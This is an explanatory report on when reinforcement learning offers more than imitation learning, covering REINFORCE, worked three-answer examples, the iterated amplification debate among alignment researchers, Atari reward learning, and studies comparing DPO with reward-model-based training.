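# Supervised learning from demonstrations versus reinforcement learning: when RL offers something that imitation cannot

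## What are the two ways of training, and what is an amplified overseer?

Supervised learning from demonstrations and reinforcement learning (RL) are two ways of training a machine-learning model to do a task. In supervised learning from demonstrations, or imitation, someone supplies examples of good output, and training raises the probability that the model produces the same output. In RL, the model makes its own attempts, a person or program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Robotics researchers have long used both methods, as do developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The choice between them also matters for iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that no person can do or check unaided. In this proposal, the teacher is a person helped by many copies of the model. This teacher can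 supply examples as well as scores, which raises the question of why scores are needed.

In this report, the learner is the model being trained. The overseer is whoever or whatever supplies the training signal, as demonstrations, scores or both.

A language model's first training, on a very large amount of text, teaches it only to predict the next word. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a model at this stage that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions often appear in lists. Imitation and RL turn such a model into one that answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the training of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, began with about 10,000 demonstrations, most of them from human writers, and finished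 with RL on about 31,000 questions, using scores from a second model trained on people's comparisons between answers.

### The two updates

Take a learner that answers questions. For a question x it assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible answer y, and training adjusts the parameters, the many numbers inside the model that fix those probabilities. In imitation the demonstrator supplies pairs of questions and answers, and training lowers this quantity, averaged over the pairs:

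loss = −log p(y | x)

This is the negative log-likelihood. It is zero when the learner assigns the demonstrated answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per word, so training corrects the learner on every word. The loss doesn't measure quality, so if the demonstrator makes a mistake, training copies it as faithfully as everything else.

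The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over answers y drawn from P. It is zero only when P and Q are the same, and swapping them usually changes its value. Lowering the negative log-likelihood also lowers the KL divergence with the demonstrator as P and the learner as Q, because the two quantities differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the learner.

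RL has no target answer. The learner draws an answer y from its own probabilities, the overseer returns a score r(x, y), and training tries to raise the average score. The difficulty is that a person who gives an answer 0.6 has not said how the score would have changed had some parameter been slightly larger. REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this by asking only how the parameters affect the probability of the answer:

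change in parameters = step size × r(x, y) × ∇ log p(y | x)

The last factor is the gradient of the log-probability, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises log p(y | x) fastest. A high score produces a long step in that direction, a score of zero produces no step, and a negative score produces a step the other way. The steps are noisy because they depend on which answers the learner drew. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score, from each score. As Lambert shows, this reduces the noise without changing the expected step, and an answer that scores below the baseline now loses probability directly.

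Each step of imitation also moves the parameters along ∇ log p(y | x), but y comes from a demonstrator instead of the learner, and no score multiplies the step. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two gradients and, following earlier work, treats imitation as a special case of RL in which the demonstrated answer gets a score of 1/p(y | x) and every other answer gets zero. The less likely the learner is to produce the demonstrated answer, the higher its score, which exactly offsets how rarely the learner would sample it. An ordinary overseer's scores don't make this correction, and the effects are visible even in a very small example.

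### Three answers

Suppose a question has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The learner gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the overseer scores them 0, 0.6 and 1. The demonstrator always gives B. The demonstrator and the overseer may well be the same person, since someone can recognise C as the best answer even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

The learner stores one number, called a logit, for each answer. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. With a step size of 1, the first steps change the logits as follows. The RL column is averaged over the answers the learner might draw.

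| Answer | Learner's probability | Overseer's score | First imitation step | First RL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | +0.75 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | −0.05 | +0.04 |

The RL column in the table averages the steps for A, B and C, weighted by their probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. When the learner draws A, the score is zero and the logits don't change. When it draws B, the step is 0.6 times the imitation step for B, or −0.42, +0.45 and −0.03. When it draws C, the step is −0.70, −0.25 and +0.95. Multiplying each answer's probability by its score minus the average score, which here is 0.20, gives the same figures more quickly. For C, that is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04.

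So the first RL step favours B over C, although C has the higher score, because the learner gives B five times as often and REINFORCE can reward only the answers the learner gives. As B becomes more common, the average score rises towards 0.6, and C's higher score then raises it above 0.6. Once the learner gives B with probability 0.90 and C with probability 0.10, the average is 0.64. B now scores below average, so the next step moves B's logit by −0.036 and C's by +0.036. If training continues long enough, RL converges on C, with an average score of 1.

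With imitation, the model ends up producing B, with an average score of 0.6. More demonstrations of B do not help, because imitation never uses the overseer's evaluation of C, and training on B makes C less likely.

The RL result assumes that the learner makes enough attempts. In a batch of ten attempts, C has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of never appearing, and a batch without C provides no evidence that C is good.

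The example also shows why the order matters in a KL divergence. With the demonstrator as P and the learner as Q, the divergence is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. If the two are swapped, it is infinite, because the learner often gives A and the demonstrator never does.

Developers often add a penalty to the RL objective to keep the learner near the base model, the model as it stood before this stage of training. They maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence of the learner from the base model, so a larger β penalises drift more. The probabilities that maximise this objective are proportional to the base model's probabilities times exp(score/β). For the three answers, B is still the most likely at β = 0.5, with A, B and C at about 0.37, 0.44 and 0.19. At β = 0.2 the probabilities are about 0.05, 0.38 and 0.57. C therefore becomes more likely as β shrinks, but any penalty leaves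 some probability on A and B.

### Why one scored answer is a one-step problem

Textbook RL concerns long chains of decisions. In the cart-and-pole exercise that Lambert uses, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and each push changes the situation in which the program must choose the next one. When the pole falls, the hard part is working out which of the many pushes caused the fall. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

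A model that answers a question and receives one score is in a simpler position. The question comes from a list, the answer doesn't affect which question comes next, and the episode ends with the score. RL researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, which stays the same after each pull and payoff. Because the right answer depends on the question, the full name is a contextual bandit.

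Yet a language model writes its answer word by word, which looks like a series of decisions. In the comments on William Saunders's post *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he didn't see why anyone would want RL for a one-step problem, since RL is typically a tool for hard credit assignment. Paul Christiano, who had proposed iterated amplification, replied that the training still needs REINFORCE and a baseline because the model produces words one at a time, and that it could be called "contextual bandits".

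Shah then described answering a question in reinforcement learning terms. The situation is the question plus the unfinished answer, and the decision is which word to write next. Every decision scores zero except the one that ends the answer, which receives the overseer's score for the whole answer.

Both descriptions lead to the same REINFORCE step. Since log p(y | x) is a sum over the words, multiplying its gradient by the final score multiplies each word's contribution by that score. Adding a word also has an entirely predictable effect, unlike pushing a cart. Some of the credit assignment problem remains within the answer, because a bad sentence in a good essay gets the essay's high score. Some RL methods therefore train an extra model to estimate the final score from the unfinished answer, and use that estimate as a baseline for each word. Others give every word the same credit.

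The one-step description doesn't fit when the learner acts on something that responds, such as when it sends a query to a search engine and has to read the results.

### The usual reasons for preferring scores

Verma opens the case for RL with a model that answered questions using a search engine. Its training data held thousands of expert traces in which a person searched, found too little, and searched again with a better query before answering. After imitating these traces, the model wrote tidy queries and confident answers, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma concludes that the model learned from the traces what searching looks like, but not when another search is worthwhile.

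Cases like this lead to an argument with three parts. First, sometimes nobody can demonstrate the task. Verma writes that imitation can reach whatever a person can show but not what a person can only judge; a rule such as "search again when the results are thin" covers more situations than anyone could write out. Second, judging is often easier than demonstrating. An overseer can check a mathematics answer against the known result, or run tests on a patch to a program, without knowing how to produce either. Third, a model that copies its demonstrator can at best equal the demonstrator, just as the learner in the three-answer example stops at B.

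Verma argues that RL makes sense when someone can check the outcome, but that developers should use imitation when the available demonstrations are already better than anything the learner would reach alone. RL also takes a lot of compute, because the learner must write out a complete attempt before each score, and at scale this takes more compute than updating the parameters. When people say that judging is easier than demonstrating, they mean that it takes the overseer less effort, but RL may well need more compute than imitation.

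Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), had listed much the same reasons for using RL years earlier: there is no demonstrator, evaluating takes less effort than demonstrating, or the goal is to outdo the demonstrator. But Dai used the list to point out that none of these reasons seemed to apply to the teacher in iterated amplification.

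### A teacher made of copies of its pupil

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from the problem that both kinds of training need a signal, which is hard to obtain for some tasks. A program can compute the signal for the game of Go, and a person can provide it for labelling images or driving well. But a person cannot design a good transit system for a city, or reliably tell whether a proposed design is good. Replacing demonstrations with scores does not solve this problem, because the same person would have to give the scores.

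Their solution is to let the person, H, call on copies of the learner, X. The composite system, Amplify^H(X), consists of H and several copies of X working on one problem. X then learns from that system as it would have learned from H alone. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates how a problem is decomposed with the example of defending a computer network. A round of training on that task runs as follows.

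1. The person breaks the question up. "Defend these servers and routers" becomes three subquestions: what attacks threaten the servers, what attacks threaten the routers, and how the two might interact.
2. Copies of the current learner answer the subquestions, each copy working on its own part.
3. The person reads the subanswers and combines them into an answer to the original question.
4. Training distils the result: it adjusts the learner so that it gives an answer of that quality directly, with no person and no helpers.
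5. The improved learner supplies the copies for the next round, and the cycle repeats.

At the start X answers at random, so the composite system is no better than the person alone. The person can still handle very small tasks, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, and X learns to do those. With X's reliable help on small tasks, the person can manage slightly larger ones, which X then learns too. At every point the composite system should be somewhat more capable than a single copy of X, so X's training target improves as X does. Without distillation, each question would lead to subquestions, and those to further subquestions, so the number of helpers would grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

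The scheme assumes that people can split hard tasks into easier ones, and that a group of copies of the learner, coordinated by a person, does better than one copy alone. An amplified overseer is one that does better than a single copy of the learner, whether its advantage comes from using more copies, from tools or from more time to think.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five small algorithmic tasks. One was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 directed links. A person could build long routes by joining short ones, and the learner had to learn the whole task from these joining steps. To reduce the person's work, the method also trains a second model, H′, to predict how H splits questions and combines answers. H′ then generates most of the training data. In these experiments, H was a hand-written program rather than a person.

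The learner mastered all five tasks almost as fast as a comparison model trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers, but it used about twice as much computation per question. The result shows that training can remain stable when a learner learns from an amplified version of itself. As the paper acknowledges, this is not evidence that people can split up real problems in the same way, because the tasks came with known decompositions.

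### Copying the overseer or pleasing it

The distillation in step 4 can use either form of training, so iterated amplification has two versions. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes M for the model and Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M. In imitative amplification, M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M). With unlimited data, model size and training time, this would converge on what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an enormous tree of people who consult one another, with no machine judgement in it. In approval-based amplification, which Hubinger treats as a separate proposal, M produces answers, Amp(M) scores each one for approval, and RL makes the approved answers more likely.

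Both versions use the same overseer but train the learner on its answers to different questions. In imitative amplification, the overseer answers a question Y itself, and the learner is trained on that answer with the negative log-likelihood loss. In approval-based amplification, the learner samples an answer X, the overseer answers "How good is answer X to Y?", and the learner is updated with a REINFORCE step. The overseer can give subquestions to copies of the learner in both cases, because a person can also break up the question of how good an answer is. Shah's comment adds a variant of the approval-based form in which the overseer picks the better of two answers.

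The 2018 experiments used imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the amplified overseer and train the learner to maximise it. In the 2019 comments, Christiano described RL as the distillation method he usually had in mind.

Dai was puzzled about what RL would add to imitation when the teacher is an amplified overseer. Dai, Shah, Saunders and Christiano discussed this during 2018 and 2019 in comment threads on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites. An ordinary teacher may be unable to demonstrate a task, but an amplified overseer exists to do tasks that the learner cannot yet do, and it can write its answers down. Those answers are already better than the learner's and improve with every round, so a learner that only keeps up with its overseer also keeps improving.

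Saunders replied that with limited computing power, a learner might find it much easier to produce something the overseer approves of than to reproduce what the overseer does. He added that using RL would let the scheme benefit from the rest of the field's progress with RL. Christiano was mainly concerned that if RL makes models much more capable, a safe method without it will lose to unsafe methods that use it. He granted that this worry disappears if RL adds nothing, so his argument doesn't answer Dai's question. He also objected that a learner too small to copy the overseer exactly may copy it badly. Saunders argued that with unlimited computation, an imitation-style update and a REINFORCE update would arrive at the same answers.

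If the overseer in the three-answer example has enough helpers to consider A, B and C before replying, it now answers C, because it scores C at 1, and C becomes the demonstration. The first imitation step raises C's logit by 0.95, while the first RL step raised it by 0.04 on average. Both kinds of training now end at C, but imitation gets there much sooner at the same step size.

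## Is RL needed when nobody can demonstrate the task?

The clearest case for RL is a task that people can judge but cannot do. Someone who has never cracked a safe can see that the door is open, and a poor video-game player can still say which of two clips shows better play. There are no demonstrations to imitate in such cases, but an RL learner can still start learning as long as it sometimes succeeds and the judge recognizes when it does.

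The learner may never succeed, though, and an older experiment on video games shows what happens then. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. The programs had recordings of human play as demonstrations. An annotator also compared pairs of clips of the program's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and picked the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and its predictions supplied the scores for RL. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points, which let the researchers run many more variants.

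After 50 million steps of play, imitation followed by RL beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough for this. In about half the games, the demonstrations brought no clear benefit over RL from comparisons alone. But in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, RL from comparisons alone made no progress. Both games reward the player only after a long run of correct moves. A program that starts by pressing buttons at random achieves nothing in either of the clips being compared, so the annotator's choice between them carries almost no information.

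Human annotators tried to help by favouring clips where the programs seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but the programs then got stuck repeating the same fruitless moves. Recordings of human play worked better. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough to improve the results significantly.

The runs without demonstrations come close to testing a task that nobody can demonstrate, although people can play all nine games. These runs show that a competent judge isn't enough, because someone or something has to produce a success for the judge to recognise.

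### Must the overseer be a codebreaker?

An amplified overseer can write out answers that the person alone could not, but the person still has to know how to split up the task. Dai gave the example of designing a strong encryption system, where one subtask is to try to break a candidate design. To train the learner by imitation, the person must construct a tree of subquestions that leads to an attack. That seems to require an expert cryptanalyst, and even an expert might know only the standard attacks. With RL, the person only has to recognise a successful attack, which looks much easier.

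Christiano replied that he didn't see why building the tree would take an expert. Imitation can copy RL directly, at roughly the same computational cost, if the overseer splits a task X like this:

1. Solve X.
2. Solve X.
3. Generate a random candidate solution.
4. Evaluate the three proposals and take the best one.

Copies of the current learner handle the first two steps. The fourth step requires only the ability to tell a good attack from a bad one, which is all Dai had asked of the overseer in RL. The winner of the three becomes the demonstration that the learner trains to reproduce.

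This procedure gets its strength from repetition, since the overseer never compares more than three candidates at a time. Suppose that the learner copies the overseer perfectly, that every call gives an independent draw, and that the untrained learner offers one random candidate. In the first round, the overseer picks the best of three random candidates. Once the learner has copied that behaviour, each of its answers is as good as the best of three. In the second round, the overseer chooses among two of these answers and one new random candidate, which is equivalent to picking the best of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. In general, if the learner's answers are as good as the best of n random candidates before a round, they are as good as the best of 2n + 1 afterwards. After k rounds, they are as good as the best of 2^(k+1) − 1.

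Now suppose that one random candidate in a thousand breaks the cipher. The chance that the learner's answer breaks it is 1 − 0.999^n.

| Rounds of training | Effective number of candidates | Chance of a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 15 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 127 | 12% |
| 9 | 1,023 | 64% |
| 11 | 4,095 | 98% |

At the start, nobody in this process knows how to break the cipher. The overseer can recognise a break, and the model learns to produce one through imitation.

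However, the result depends heavily on the two assumptions. If the learner becomes so predictable that both calls return the same answer, each round adds one candidate instead of doubling the number. Nine rounds then give ten candidates and a 1% chance of success. Perfect copying is even harder to achieve. In the first round, only about three demonstrations in a thousand contain a working attack, so a batch of 300 has a 41% chance of containing none, leaving the learner no success to copy. For a cipher with a 128-bit key, where a random guess is right about once in 3 × 10^38 tries, the formula still gives good odds after 127 rounds, but no data set from the early rounds would include a correct key.

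RL has the same trouble, as shown by the Atari programs that made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge. So the recursion shows that an overseer who can only judge is no worse off with imitation than with RL, but not that imitation can solve problems RL cannot.

The overseer can also improve on random guessing without becoming an expert. *Amplification Discussion Notes*, a summary of an online chat between Christiano, Dai, Saunders and Andreas Stuhlmüller, records some of Christiano's suggestions for generating candidates, such as building a new example by analogy to a known one. If analogies to known attacks raised the success rate of a single candidate from one in a thousand to one in fifty, five rounds would give a 72% chance of a working attack, compared with 6% for random candidates.

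Christiano didn't recommend the best-of-three recipe, which he considered as dangerous as RL because it searches for whatever the overseer rates highly. He hoped for ways of splitting tasks that would avoid this search. He also accepted that some problems have no internal structure to exploit, so nobody has a better strategy for them than trying things and seeing what works.

Where a problem does have such structure, the overseer doesn't need to search for complete solutions. The five algorithmic tasks from 2018 had this structure. OpenAI pointed out that building a complete solution by hand from the small steps would take exponential effort. Nobody could therefore have demonstrated the tasks at full size, but imitation was still enough to learn them.

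### Do the two methods reach the same answer?

The codebreaking recipe is a special case of Saunders's claim that imitation and RL reach the same answers when computation is unlimited. To support this claim, Saunders, writing as William_S, compared two updates. Both start from a question Y and a set D of possible answers, and both use the amplified overseer's reply to "How good is answer X to Y?"

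| | Saunders's imitation update | REINFORCE update |
|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | The learner's own answer, then many samples from D | One sample from the learner |
| Use of the score | Compare candidates and keep the best, X* | Multiply the step by the score |
| Direction of the step | ∇p(X*) | ∇log p(X) |

If distillation is also perfect, Saunders wrote, both updates converge on the answer that the overseer scores highest.

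In the comments under the post, Shah objected that neither update is imitation. Replacing the overseer's score with an ordinary reward function turns the left-hand column into a standard kind of RL that combines random search with gradient steps. For real imitation, Shah said, the overseer should answer many questions and the learner should copy the answers. Dai objected similarly that if the overseer makes only a limited search on question Y and settles for a decent answer, a learner that imitates the overseer should settle for the same answer, because imitation gives it no reason to look for a better one.

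The mathematics supports Shah's view. Ordinary imitation moves the parameters along ∇log p(X*), but Saunders wrote ∇p(X*), which is the same gradient multiplied by p(X*). That product is the average REINFORCE step for an overseer that scores X* at 1 and every other answer at 0. In the three-answer example from the previous section, X* is C, which the learner gives with probability 0.05. Saunders's imitation update initially raises C's logit by about 0.05, which is close to the average RL step of 0.04 and far below the 0.95 of ordinary imitation.

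Saunders replied that he meant a version of imitation in which the human can do anything, including going through every possible answer and choosing the one with the highest score. Imitation allows this by default. To prevent it, the designers would have to tell the human to make only limited searches, which Saunders thought might be hard to do without making the system less capable.

Imitation and RL don't converge on the same answer in general, but an overseer can make them converge by answering Y with a search for the answer it would score highest. A perfect copy of that overseer gives the answer that RL is heading for. If the overseer searches less thoroughly, imitation reproduces whatever the overseer found, while RL continues to train towards the top score. RL searches on every question because the search is part of the training algorithm, whereas in imitation the overseer decides whether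 to search, how far, and on which questions.

The best-of-three recipe shows this on a small scale. On their own, the person in the three-answer example would demonstrate B, although they would recognise C as better. With the recipe, they get one answer from each of two copies of the learner, add a third picked at random with equal odds of A, B and C, and demonstrate the one they like best. They miss C only if neither copy offers it and the random answer isn't C, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 2/3, or about 0.60. So C is the demonstration about 40% of the time in the first round. If the learner copies these proportions perfectly and the process repeats, the probabilities change as follows.

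| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| After round 1 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| After round 2 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| After round 3 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The learner imitates throughout and never receives a score. It ends up near C because the person's preferences decide which answers become demonstrations.

Saunders was most optimistic about systems that mix the two methods, choosing between them question by question. A program playing an Atari game could use RL to answer "What is a good action to take now?", maximising the overseer's rating of the action. It could learn to answer "How good is this action?" by imitating an overseer who first asks for the most useful information about the action's consequences. It could then train by RL to supply information that the overseer finds useful. In such a system, a better search for information improves the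 ratings, which in turn improves the choice of actions.

Saunders also thought that imitation could converge faster than REINFORCE when it starts from good human data, because it skips exploration, but that REINFORCE could be faster if the human starting point is poor.

### Creative insight

Dai had another reason to doubt that people can break hard work into parts. After someone has thought about a problem for hours or years, a solution may suddenly come to mind. Dai guessed that the brain spends that time building and testing ways of thinking about the problem, and using them to guide a search. People can't observe these processes, so they can't write them down as subquestions for helpers. An RL system could be trained in a series of increasingly complex virtual environments and develop its own heuristics without anyone having to describe them. An amplified system that relied on what people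 can put into words would fall behind it.

Christiano answered that if an RL agent can learn to be creative, so can an amplified learner, because the overseer can run the search itself. Dai objected that this would be hopelessly slow, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with problem size. Christiano pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, where the tree of possible moves is far too large to explore fully. AlphaZero explores a small part of the tree, trains a network to quickly imitate the result of that search, and then searches again with the improved network, which in effect lets it look deeper.

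Saunders sketched how the same idea could work for puzzles with a hidden string of binary digits. The learner would first learn to solve short puzzles efficiently, then use that skill to search for longer strings. Dai found a gap in this sketch. Suppose the learner can find strings of ten digits. There are 1,024 of them, but it has learned to predict the first digit from the puzzle, so it usually has to check only half. The overseer then splits an eleven-digit puzzle into two subquestions, one for strings that start with 0 and one for strings that start with 1. Each subquestion fixes the first digit and leaves ten open. The learner can predict only the first digit, so its skill doesn't help with either subquestion, and each search can take up to 1,024 checks.

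Saunders suggested also asking the learner, before each search, how likely a partial string is to lead to a solution. From its experience with short puzzles, the learner could answer that one first digit is much more likely to work than the other, and the overseer could begin with the strings that start with that digit. This doesn't help in the worst case, when the likelier digit is wrong, but it shortens the search on average. Dai replied that the fix works only if the overseer can guess what form the learner's trick takes. The learner might instead have discovered a procedure that produces whole guesses in a good order, and a question about partial strings would not reveal it.

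Saunders thought a few general-purpose questions might capture enough of what the learner knows, because each round only has to extend the search a little further, but he wasn't sure this fully solved the problem. He set aside puzzles in which solving small cases doesn't help with large ones. People can't solve such puzzles either. One example is finding an input that produces a given output from a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to be practically impossible to reverse.

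The best-of-three recipe avoids much of Dai's objection. The overseer asks two copies of the learner to solve the whole eleven-digit puzzle, rather than asking for strings that start with 0, and the copies can use any trick they have, even if the overseer doesn't know it exists. The trick may not extend from ten digits to eleven, but that depends on how well the learner generalises, and an RL learner with the same abilities would run the same risk. People's inability to report their heuristics is therefore a problem for an overseer who has to write out a method, but not for one who can recognise a solution when a copy produces it.

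AlphaZero is good evidence that a network trained to copy the results of a search can acquire heuristics nobody wrote down. It is weaker evidence about scientific insight, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Christiano and colleagues describe iterated amplification as closely related to Expert Iteration, the method of searching and then training a network to imitate the search, but without an external reward, so the overseer has to judge the results. A new theory may look no better than its rivals until years of work have gone into it. An overseer who cannot tell which theory is promising will choose badly in amplification and would also give the wrong scores in RL.

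### Where the demonstrations come from

Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a comparison between imitation and RL is ill-defined unless it states where the demonstrations came from. They can be human answers, solutions found by search, or attempts accepted by a verifier (a program or model that checks answers). The loss is the same in each case, but the learner gets very different information. Discussions of language models often overlook this when they compare imitation of human-written answers with RL on the model's own attempts and treat the result as a verdict on the two methods.

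Li and Liu's argument is conceptual and includes no experiment. When RL beats imitation of ordinary demonstrations, the advantage may come from the RL update or from generating and checking extra candidates. They therefore recommend comparing RL with imitation of samples that a verifier, a reward model or a search has selected. That comparison only makes sense if some attempts succeed, because otherwise neither method has anything to learn from.

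The Atari experiment doesn't meet this standard. Ibarz and colleagues gave the imitation baseline a fixed set of human recordings, while the RL runs also had millions of steps of the program's own play and up to 6,800 comparisons. They didn't test a program that imitated the best of its own games. Their results show that adding attempts and judgements to a few human recordings helps a great deal, but not how much of the gain required RL.

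## Is judging cheaper than demonstrating, and does it stay cheaper when the judge is amplified?

Even when someone can demonstrate a task, RL may be the better choice if judging an attempt takes less work than producing a good one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. The textbook example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network of towns that visits each town exactly once. A program can check a proposed trip through 20 towns by looking up 20 roads. Finding such a trip is harder, because there are about 6 × 10^16 possible orders, and most computer scientists believe that no method finds one quickly in every large network.

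In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call a gap like this computational. They distinguish it from an aesthetic gap, where a reader recognises great prose without being able to write it, and a factual gap, where a model confirms that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital. A computational gap belongs to the problem itself, while a factual gap depends on the model's training and can open, close or reverse.

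Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could state the facts and tell true versions from false ones. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. More training usually closed this gap, though in one model with 3.8 billion parameters, the ability to state the facts never caught up with the ability to recognise them. Training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to state the invented facts faster than the ability to recognise them.

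The researchers then changed the answers and trained the models only on the new versions. The models stated the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct when asked to judge, so they were better at demonstrating than at judging.

Judging also loses its advantage when the only way to check an answer is to work it out again. An accountant checking a total with no one else's figures to compare it to must add up the same columns as the person who produced it.

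### Does it help to train a judge first?

If people can compare answers more easily than they can write them, a developer can train a reward model to predict their comparisons, then use RL to find answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the learner on the comparisons without a reward model. It raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's, with both measured against the base model's probabilities.

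Training a reward model on people's comparisons and then running RL against it usually works better in practice than training the policy on the comparisons directly. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) found this puzzling in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, because the reward model gets all its information about people's preferences from the comparisons, and the learner's attempts add none, so the extra step can only preserve or lose information.

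They first proved that, under ideal conditions, the two routes end at the same place. Both assume that the probability of people preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The longer route first finds the scores r that make the observed comparisons most likely, then trains the learner to maximise its average score plus a bonus for spreading its probability over many answers. The best learner for this objective gives each answer y a probability p(y) proportional to exp(r(y)). The direct route replaces r(y) with log p(y) and fits the learner's probabilities to the comparisons in one step.

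Suppose the two model classes are equally rich, meaning that the scoring functions the reward model can represent are exactly the log-probabilities of the possible learners. Both routes then search the same set of functions for the best fit to the same data, so they find the same one. The RL step only converts that function, log p, back into the learner p. If we replace the bonus for spreading out with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the direct route becomes DPO, and the two routes still agree as long as the learner can represent the best solution.

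The three-answer example from the first section shows this. Suppose people prefer B to A three times in four, C to B three times in four, and C to A nine times in ten. Scores of 0, 1.10 and 2.20 for A, B and C fit these preferences exactly. Their exponentials are 1, 3 and 9, so RL ends with probabilities of 0.08, 0.23 and 0.69. Fitting the probabilities directly gives the same three numbers, because C must be three times as likely as B, and B three times as likely as A.

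### The summarisation experiment

The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* matched these conditions as closely as the researchers could manage, yet the two routes still produced different results. The task was to summarise online posts, using two small Pythia language models (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters) that had already learned to imitate human summaries. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the model won.

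Offline DPO trained on a fixed set of human comparisons. Online DPO used the same comparisons to train a reward model of the same size as the learner. It then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the learner, ranked them with the reward model, and applied the DPO update to the best and the worst. Both methods used the same loss, settings and starting model.

| Training after imitation | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model |
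|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by about six points at both model sizes, with the same number of training steps. A second offline pass closed less than half the gap on the smaller model.

Swamy and colleagues examined the explanations that other researchers had offered. Some had suggested that the learner's own samples bring new information, but here the labels on those samples came from a reward model trained only on the original comparisons. Others had argued that online methods keep the learner closer to the base model, but both runs used the same penalty. A third idea was that extra samples make the optimisation easier, even if they are redundant. If so, nearly tripling the number of posts should have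 helped a good deal, but it raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%.

Reward models may benefit more than learners do from varied data. To test this, the researchers replaced the human comparisons with a narrower set, using only summaries from the imitation-trained model and having GPT-4o pick the winners. Online training on top of offline DPO still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%. They could not rule out a fifth explanation, that reward models handle unfamiliar answers better. Their reward models did rank such answers more accurately, but they were also better at predicting held-out comparisons of familiar answers, which this explanation doesn't account for.

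The explanation they favour starts from the generation-verification gap. A rule for recognising a good summary may be much simpler than a procedure for writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. Training a reward model first finds a simple rule that fits the comparisons. RL then finds a learner that is optimal for that rule, so together the two steps search only the learners that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas offline DPO has to search all learners. A narrower search can succeed with less data, because picking one learner out of a thousand takes at least 10 yes-or-no comparisons, while picking one out of a million takes at least 20.

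If this is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as complicated as writing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports two tests of this prediction on the 1.4B model. In the first, summaries were only two words long, so there was little writing to learn. Online training on top of offline DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with a rise from 49.7% to 59.3% on full summaries. The second used ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with a hidden human summary. A reward model can predict this score well only if it can work out the hidden summary, and a model that can do that can also write it. With online training, the score went from 0.354 to 0.352. In a separate test, reward models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters were about equally good at choosing among the summaries of a 6.9-billion-parameter writer, so the judge could be smaller than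 the writer.

These results fit the explanation, but cutting summaries to two words changes more than the size of the gap, and all the tests use one task and one family of small models. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, also dispute part of the reasoning. A model trained with DPO can itself serve as a judge, since it implicitly scores an answer by how much training has raised that answer's probability. Such judges do worse than separate reward models. Swamy and colleagues say this is because the judges have to learn something as complex as writing, but Razin and colleagues prove that they don't have to.

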